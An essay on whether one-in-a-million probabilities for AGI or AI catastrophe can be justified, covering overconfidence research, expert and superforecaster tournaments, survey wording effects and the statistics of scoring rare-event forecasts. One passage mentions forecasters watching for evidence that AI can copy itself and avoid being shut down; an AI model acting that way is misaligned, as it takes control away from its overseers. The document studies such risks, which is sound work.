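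Few people who put the chance of AGI this century at one in a million would be as hard to persuade as that number implies. Suppose one of them says she would raise her probability to 10% if an AI system did her own job well for a year, and she thinks this event is 100 times more likely if AGI is coming than if it isn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and dividing by 100 gives starting odds of 1 to 900. Her actual starting probability is therefore about 0.1%, roughly a thousand times the one she stated.

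### Alexander's argument

Alexander asks what it would mean to be wrong only once in a million statements of the same kind. He has the reader imagine writing predictions about the next century of technology, 25 to a page, such as that there will be no superintelligent AI, no simple engineering fix for global warming, and no proof that P = NP. A book as long as *War and Peace*, about 1,500 pages, would hold 37,500 predictions, so a million would fill about 27 such books. Someone who gives superintelligence one chance in a million should expect at most one mistake in all 27 books.

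The test is useful only if the other predictions are about as contested as the one in question, and people will disagree about which ones are. Anyone could safely fill the 27 volumes with predictions like "no one will build a perpetual motion machine in Ohio", "in Oregon" and so on. Still, Alexander's three examples are fair comparisons for a prediction about AI, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing even one volume of predictions like those without a mistake.

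His other argument is easier to check, because it uses only multiplication. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than any who have lived, and a 1% chance that they would then invent human-level AI within the century. That route alone gives a probability of one in 10,000. Or suppose there is a 10% chance that a rat's brain contains all the difficult parts of intelligence, so that the rest is a matter of scale, and a 10% chance that researchers can match a rat this century. That gives one in 100. Anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million must think every such route is at least that unlikely, including routes they have never considered. They may have good reasons to reject both of these, but if even one two-part route has a 1% chance for each part, their estimate is at least a hundred times too low.

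### The exchange over Dylan Matthews's number

A week earlier Alexander had criticised a much smaller number, given by Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox. At a conference on charity, people had told Matthews that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk "still trumps global poverty", because so many people might live in the future. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints the passage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that there could be 10⁵² future lives. Matthews answered that the probabilities in such arguments "are literally just made up". He wrote that giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity working on AI risk, might cut the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives on average. Or it might cut the chance by a decimal with more than sixty zeros and save almost nobody, and he did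 not believe anyone could tell which.

Alexander counted the zeros as 10⁻⁶⁶ in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) and as 10⁻⁶⁷ in the later post; Matthews's own multiplication implies 10⁻⁶⁵. To show what such a number means, Alexander imagined that in one particular second a tornado picks up a researcher, a meteorite hits him and a terrorist bomb goes off beneath him. The next presidential election is a tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the researcher has won the lottery twice running. Multiplying rough chances for all this gave 10⁻⁶⁵. (Alexander put a Trump–Sanders contest at one in 10,000. Within a year Trump had won his party's nomination and Sanders had come second in the other's, so even an essay on this subject may have included a number that was too low.)

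Matthews never said that he believed the smaller figure, 10⁻⁶⁵. He made up two figures to show that the conclusion depends on which one a person picks, so *On Overconfidence* is unfair in treating the smaller one as his suggestion. But his argument does require that figure to be plausible, and it isn't. Suppose that $10 billion of research would lower the risk by one percentage point and that every dollar does equal work. Then $1,000 would lower it by 10⁻⁹. Even if that estimate were a billion times too high, the reduction would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still far larger than 10⁻⁶⁵. Matthews's complaint still holds in part, because nobody can choose with any confidence between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁷, which differ by a factor of 100 million.

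The exchange also confused the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that one small donation would prevent it. The chance that a donation makes the difference can be tiny even if the danger is large, much as one vote hardly ever decides an election that either side could win. MIRI replied that Matthews had misunderstood its position, which did not depend on a very small chance of disaster.

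### How often people are wrong when they are sure

Alexander supports his case with figures from psychology. He reports that people who say they are 99% sure of an answer are wrong about 20% of the time, and that people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million are wrong 5% of the time.

Findings of this kind go back to experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977, which the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes. They first asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and asked how likely their answers were to be right. When people said 100%, they were right only 70–85% of the time. In case people had misunderstood the probability scale, the psychologists asked for odds instead in another experiment. Participants judged which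 cause of death killed more Americans in each of more than a hundred pairs, and gave the odds that they were right. Their odds were fairly accurate up to about 3 to 1. At 100 to 1 they were right 73% of the time, and at odds between 10,000 and 1,000,000 to 1 they were right 85–90% of the time.

The psychologists then gave a new group a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities, but the overconfidence remained. They offered other participants the chance to bet on the answers those participants had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and most accepted.

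These results don't apply to every kind of judgement. People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on very easy ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) found that overconfidence also depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the questions. It nearly disappeared when they drew German cities at random and asked which of two was larger, but returned with a typical set of general-knowledge questions, which tend to include many with surprising answers. According to the same textbook, little or no overconfidence appears among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who all regularly find out whether they were right.

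It would therefore be wrong to use the 5% from a quiz as the probability of AGI. But the experiments show that when people without training or feedback say "a million to one", they mostly mean that they feel sure, and nobody has had regular feedback on predictions about the next hundred years of technology.

A survey that Alexander cites shows the same thing, even though the right answer is unknown. Of about 1,400 readers of the website Less Wrong, around 80 were at least 99.9% certain that there is other intelligent life in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% certain that there isn't. One of the groups must be wrong, so at least 80 of those 250 people, or 32%, were wrong despite being at least 99.9% certain.

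### Scientists who said it couldn't be done

Alexander adds that experts have often dismissed a technology shortly before someone built it. His best-known example is Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Within a day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

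Exactly what Rutherford dismissed is less clear than the anecdote suggests. Today in Science History quotes The Times, in which he speaks of "these atoms" and hopes to learn more about them in the next few years. A cabled summary, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), is more sweeping. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, which is indeed a hopeless way to produce power. He did think the energy was there, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared its release before people had learned to live in peace. On this reading, he was right about the method he knew but wrong to treat it as the only one. Anyone who moves from "language models won't become AGI" to "nobody will build AGI" risks the same mistake.

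Wilbur Wright's mistake was about timing. Alexander relates that in 1901 Wilbur told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew two years later. But he already believed that flight was possible. The Library of Congress' *The Dream of Flight* records that in 1900 he wrote of being "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". The French astronomer Joseph de Lalande is the best example for Alexander's purpose. By Alexander's account, he told the French Academy that a hot air balloon was impossible less than a year before the Montgolfier brothers flew one.

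One objection is that people remember these predictions because they failed. Scientists were right that perpetual motion was impossible and that chemistry would never turn lead into gold, but people rarely cite those predictions. Enthusiasts also have a poor record. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did, but hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later.

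This reply defeats the claim that experts who say "impossible" are usually wrong. It doesn't rescue one in a million. If such denials failed only once in a million times, three failures would be the expected number from three million of them, and eminent scientists have surely not made three million comparable predictions. If they have made 300, the three failures come to 1%. (None of the three men stated a probability, so the comparison is with people who are as sure as they sounded.)

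### What does support a tiny number

Alexander accepts that people can sometimes say "one in a million" and be right. The simplest case is a lottery with a hundred million tickets and one winner. He could fill 27 volumes with the names of ticket holders who won't win, because he knows how lotteries work and many draws have tested that knowledge. But a model has to be right as well as precise. Alexander describes bankers who gave their trading strategy one chance in 10¹³⁵ of missing its targets in a given year. The financial crisis began the next year, and the strategy missed its targets. Even a small chance that the bankers' model was wrong should have raised their estimate far above that figure, as in Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments.

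A record of comparable cases can also support a very low probability, but only if the record is very long. If something has never happened in *n* trials, the statisticians' rule of three puts its chance per trial at no more than 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This limit is the chance *p* at which *n* trials without an occurrence would be only 5% likely. It solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/*n* when *p* is small. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* applies the rule to a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper limit on the risk is 1.8%. A risk of zero fits the data best, but a doctor choosing between the new agent and the old one would be unwise to assume it. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/169, or 0.6%, that the next patient will have a serious reaction.

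Getting the limit down to one in a million takes three million trials in which the event never happens. Seventy years without AGI give a limit of 3/70, or about 4% a year. Mathematical theorems have a much longer record. Alexander supposes that some 5,000 great theorems have stood for an average of 200 years each without anyone disproving them. That is a million theorem-years, so the chance that someone disproves Pythagoras' theorem next year is at most about three in a million.

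Finally, a near-zero probability can be justified because the claim is very specific. If a millionth of a dartboard is blue and the rest is red, even a terrible player can be confident of missing the blue. Similarly, the prediction that a company in Ghent will announce AGI on 14 March 2034 deserves a tiny probability whatever one thinks of AI. But this reasoning is easy to misuse. In 2015 someone could have pointed out that about 150 million Americans were eligible to be president and given Hillary Clinton one chance in 150 million of winning. She was leading in the polls, so her chances were far better than those of an eligible American picked at random.

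"AGI this century" is not a specific claim in this sense, because it covers any builder, any method and any date up to 2100. "An AI catastrophe this century" is harder to classify because people disagree about how specific it is. Sceptics think it requires a long chain of particular events, while people who worry about it think it could happen in many different ways.

### The sceptics' case

Brian Chau, a writer who rejects worries about AI extinction, thinks that people who refuse to put the risk below 1% are relying on an intuition from small systems. He argues in From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* that probabilities in large systems tend toward 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The same happens in more complex systems. If links are added at random to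 a large network, a route that visits every point exactly once almost certainly doesn't exist until the number of links passes a threshold, and almost certainly exists soon afterwards. Chau adds that every scientific and industrial revolution so far has run into diminishing returns well before anything like superintelligence.

The mathematics is right, but it helps only someone who knows which side of the threshold the system is on. If she is 90% sure that a network has too few links and 10% sure that it has enough, her credence that a route exists is about 10%, even though the true chance is close to 0 or 1. Chau reports a similar objection from Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, that however large the system is, the reasoning about it is a small system that can fail at an ordinary rate. Chau replies that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone brings contrary evidence or finds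 a definite flaw in it. That is reasonable for a pattern with millions of instances. But if there have been 20 technological revolutions and all of them levelled off, Laplace's rule still gives a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next one will not.

In *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) puts the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in 1,000, and perhaps below one in 10,000, and defends this estimate with arguments about the technology itself. The central argument is that general intelligence means learning quickly, which current AI doesn't do. AlphaStar, a system that Google DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. On very generous assumptions, a human professional needs 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard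 doesn't expect larger systems to close the gap. Toby Ord calculates that scaling up one kind of training by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year. Many skills, such as psychotherapy, have hardly any recordings to learn from. And most jobs keep changing, so a system that learns slowly would always be out of date.

This is a much better case than a bare "one in a million", and its probability is a thousand times higher. But part of its evidence is now out of date. Bouchard asked why language models had written trillions of words without producing a single correct new idea in any field. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Someone who started at one in 1,000 and thinks such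 results are ten times more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't should now be at about 1%.

The other arguments still have force, but they have to justify a very high level of confidence. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2032 on the assumption that current methods lead to it, then an overall probability below 0.1% requires being more than 99.75% sure that they don't. Bouchard's case also depends on nobody finding a better method in time. The field can change a lot in seven years. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, and by 2025 its successors were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

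Many sceptics would say that the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts that machines will end civilisation, because that is the extraordinary claim, and that everyone else may treat the probability as nil until there is evidence. They are partly right. Anyone can invent 200 different ways for the world to end this century. If each one excluded the others and deserved at least 1%, the total would be at least 200%, but it can't exceed 100%. So most invented catastrophes must get far less than 1%, and anyone who assigns more to a particular one has to give a reason.

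A burden of proof is a rule about who must make their case first in a court or a debate, and it doesn't set a probability. A juror who votes to acquit may privately think the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty. In Bayes' rule, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior, and that prior needs reasons too. There are fairly plain reasons to give AI catastrophe a higher prior than an arbitrary invented claim, since large companies are trying to build the machines in question and measurable progress has been fast. These reasons make one in a million a strong claim that needs its own evidence, though they don't show that the risk is 10%. A 99.9% probability of catastrophe is also a strong claim that needs its own evidence.

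### Questions to ask about a near-zero credence

- What exactly is the tiny number a probability of? It may belong to AGI by a certain date, to a catastrophe if AGI arrives, or to the effect of one person's efforts, and a good reason for one of these may be no reason for the others.
- Why one in a million rather than one in 10,000? Someone who can't think of anything that would make her choose one over the other probably means "very unlikely", and she should check whether her decision would be the same at both.
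- What could happen in the next two years that would raise the figure to 1%? If the answer is "nothing", she is treating it as zero.
- Which routes to the outcome has she considered, and what does she give each of them? Her total can't be lower than her figure for the likeliest one.
- Has the number changed since 2021? AI has surprised most forecasters since then, and a credence that stayed the same throughout may not depend on evidence at all.
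- Is there someone equally well informed who is just as sure of the opposite? If neither can find the other's mistake, both have a reason to be less certain.

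## Collecting probabilities from experts and forecasters, and checking them

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, tested whether well-informed people who disagree about a risk would change their minds after explaining their reasons to each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in tournaments on near-term events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion, with incentives both to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

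| By 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI, but the ratio between their estimates of extinction risk was about the same for AI (7.9 to 1) as for nuclear war (7.4 to 1). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Part of the dispute about AI therefore seems to be about how fragile humanity is.

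The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more, so estimates in the middle half of that group differed by up to a factor of 48.

Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Some later blamed the format, which put them in large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, reading other people's hasty notes. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation: participants may have been looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. If they had been carefully weighing evidence, the months of argument should have changed more minds.

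### What divided the two sides

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. This time the participants had video calls as well as written discussion. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

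The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed their change to something other than the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The two groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens after that. Dividing each group's risk by its chance of such AI gives a rough estimate of the risk if the AI arrives, 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

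Much of the disagreement is also about speed. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

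The two groups reached these numbers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. The concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed when humans arrived on most continents. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

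Readers of the study argued about that last difference. One pointed out that people who predict a break with the past need a theory, while those who expect continuity can cite the past. Another replied that this explains the difference but the problem remains, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. That is a strong reply unless those forecasters share a blind spot, such as a habit of expecting slow change that served them well in geopolitics.

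The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such questions helped less than the organisers had hoped. The answer to one of the best was expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

### How the wording changes the answer

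The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates during its work on the tournament. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. A follow-up survey then gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities to compare with, including these:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands tails
- 1 in 300,000: lightning kills a given person at some point in their life
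- 1 in 10,000,000: a random newborn becomes president of the United States

They then had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before.

A likely explanation is that many people believe only that extinction is possible but very unlikely, and they choose a number that looks very low on the scale in front of them. On a percentage scale 2% looks very low, but it is the same as 1 in 50, which is enormous next to the examples of lightning and the presidency. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, someone would have to write 0.0000067%.

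The survey changed the scale and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. Online commenters suggested testing them separately. One group would see the rare examples as percentages and answer in percentages. Another would see commonplace examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, and fill in the X in "1 in X". Until someone runs that experiment, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is a good measure of what the public believes.

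Nobody has shown that wording affects experts and superforecasters as much as it affects the public. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that it affects them less, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. This is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If wording moved the experts' answers by a ten-thousandth of the factor for the public, their answers would still move by a factor of 60, far more than the factor of 8 that separates them from the superforecasters. The same employee said that researchers had barely studied how people forecast low probabilities. The Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* listed finding and validating better methods among its five priorities, and after mid-2025 the Institute still described such methods as forthcoming.

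Other kinds of wording clearly do affect experts' answers. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that these researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116, 69 years later. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. Those who answered about occupations had first considered when machines would take over several particular jobs, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. AI Impacts notes that its surveys always find a large gap between these two questions.

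The answers on catastrophe had a similar flaw. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10% to the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it can't be more probable than AI causing it in any way. Each researcher may still have been consistent, since no one answered both questions. The choice of average also matters. The mean for the first question was 16.2%, over three times the median.

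Even the people who run a survey can misread its questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario, and 77% a slower one, should answer 23% even if they give rapid progress almost no chance. Readers noticed the error, and the Institute corrected its report and its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

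### How accurate the forecasts have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters scored almost the same overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public.

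Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the last covers a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
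| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on every row. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but the real ratio is much smaller because the results aren't independent. All four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Expertise also didn't always help. Climate experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

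Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen can build an excellent record this way, but that record is poor evidence about the rare occasions when something does. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

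The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but when they divided participants into four groups by accuracy, they found no clear difference in how much risk each group saw by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. These results are tentative because they rest on only 38 questions. Many more will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

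Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in 18 months of more recent AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had scored 94% by September.

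Forecasts were furthest off on original mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

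Some forecasts were accurate, and others overestimated progress. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which forecasters overestimated progress. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. The tournament is a cleaner test than Todd's review because its list of questions was fixed, whereas Todd chose which forecasts to revisit and had publicly argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, but both led to the same conclusion.

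A different bias pushes forecasts too high. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) compares two kinds of question on Metaculus. When forecasters gave a 25% chance to events decided on a fixed date, such as an election result, those events happened 23.2% of the time. Events that could happen at any time before a deadline happened only 17.1% of the time when given the same chance. "AGI by 2036" and "catastrophe by 2100" are of the second kind. People may generally overestimate the chance that something will happen by a deadline and still underestimate how fast AI will improve.

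There is a little evidence about forecasts over decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, worked with colleagues to score predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 2022. They chose two subjects that change slowly, national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Long range subjective probability*, they found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. So expertise can help with forecasts 25 years ahead, though AI is not a subject that changes slowly.

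### What the expert panel says now

LEAP's panellists answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

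These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which has a probability of 0.80. The overall probability of AGI is therefore roughly 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039 and 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050, rather than 25% and 50%.

One of the panel's other answers was soon out of date. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. A reader who uses the panel's dates should probably move them earlier, though this record doesn't show by how much.

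### Why track records barely test small risks

Even a long and excellent record may not show whether a forecaster overestimates small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that a 95% chance of seeing this in the two forecasters' average scores would require around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of overestimation from a record.

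The number depends on how large F's advantage is compared with the noise. Let *d* be F's average advantage per question, and let *V* be the variance (the usual measure of random spread) of the difference between their scores on a question. The number of questions needed is then about

*N* = 2.7 × *V* / *d*²

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance.

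F's advantage over G is tiny under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, and it comes only from events whose true probability *p* is below G's floor, ε = 0.01. On such an event, G's expected Brier penalty is larger than F's by (ε − *p*)², which adds up to *d* = ε³/3 over all *p* from 0 to ε. Under the logarithmic score, G's expected penalty is larger by about *p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p*, which adds up to *d* = ε²/4 over the same range.

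In the original thought experiment, F and G answer *different* questions. Their scores then differ mostly through luck on ordinary events, such as whether something with a 60% chance happened. This makes *V* about 0.5 for the logarithmic score and 0.08 for the Brier score, and dividing by the square of a tiny *d* gives a huge number. (Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants. With them, the logarithmic figure is nearer two billion than a hundred million.)

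If F and G answer the same questions, this luck cancels, because they give identical answers to 99% of them. Only the rare events contribute noise. For the logarithmic score, F gains about ε − *p* when such an event doesn't happen, and G gains ln(ε/*p*) when it does. Averaging the squares of these differences gives *V* = ε²/4. For the Brier score, the same steps give ε⁴/3.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
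| --- | --- | --- |
| F's average advantage, *d* | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| *V* if they answer different questions | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Questions needed | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| *V* if they answer the same questions | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed | 110,000 | 80,000 |

Counting events makes the last row easier to understand. Of the 110,000 questions, about 1,100 have a true probability below 1%. G gives each of them 1%, so she expects about 11 of the events to happen. Their average true probability is 0.5%, so only five or six do. F wins once there are enough rare events to tell five or six from 11. A tournament that asked only about rare events would need about 1,100 questions.

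People can detect a floor of 1% in forecasts if they ask everyone the same questions and include enough rare events. This is even easier if the true probabilities are far below 1%, because if none of the events in 300 such questions happened, the results would favour the lower forecaster by 20 to 1. Telling one in 10,000 from one in a million is much harder, and takes about 30,000 questions. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions in all.

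The calculation doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's broader doubt that forecasting skill carries over to AI catastrophe. A forecaster's answers to a thousand questions about rare floods, coups and bankruptcies would show whether their 1% estimates are usually too high, but anyone who applies that record to extinction caused by AI has to argue that the cases are similar enough.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

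The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other group to work hard and find the best answer, her best strategy is to look for that answer too.

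Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could all settle on something other than their best estimate. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious work leads to 500 million. Any of these wins the prize if all three choose it, and once two of them have settled on one, the third gains nothing by choosing another. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect to reach her answer by doing it too, 500 million is their only sensible choice.

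In one good test of reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to it and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule, on questions whose answers later became known. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a third group that had no reward for accuracy. In another study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies against COVID-19 by how many deaths each would prevent, though later events could not directly show whether the ranking was right.

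It is less clear that this carries over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which may be false when there is little evidence to study. The method also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. Now that the tournament's medians are public, participants in the next one could start from 0.38% or 3% and adjust slightly. Their answers would then agree more closely without being better informed.

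In the tournament, those who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities for every source of catastrophe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. Sceptics may have better judgement, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think roughly as they do. When most people give low numbers, anyone who makes this assumption and gives a low number will predict the others well. Among mostly worried experts, a sceptic who made the same assumption would predict them badly.

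### Who answers

Survey results also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The organisers found experts hard to recruit, and 51% of those who started dropped out, versus 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which would tend to raise their estimates.

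The following medians come from groups that formed in very different ways.

| Group | How its members came to answer | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts, 2022 | Joined a four-month tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Joined the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | Organisers chose them for their views | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
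| Sceptics, 2023 | Organisers chose them for their views | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
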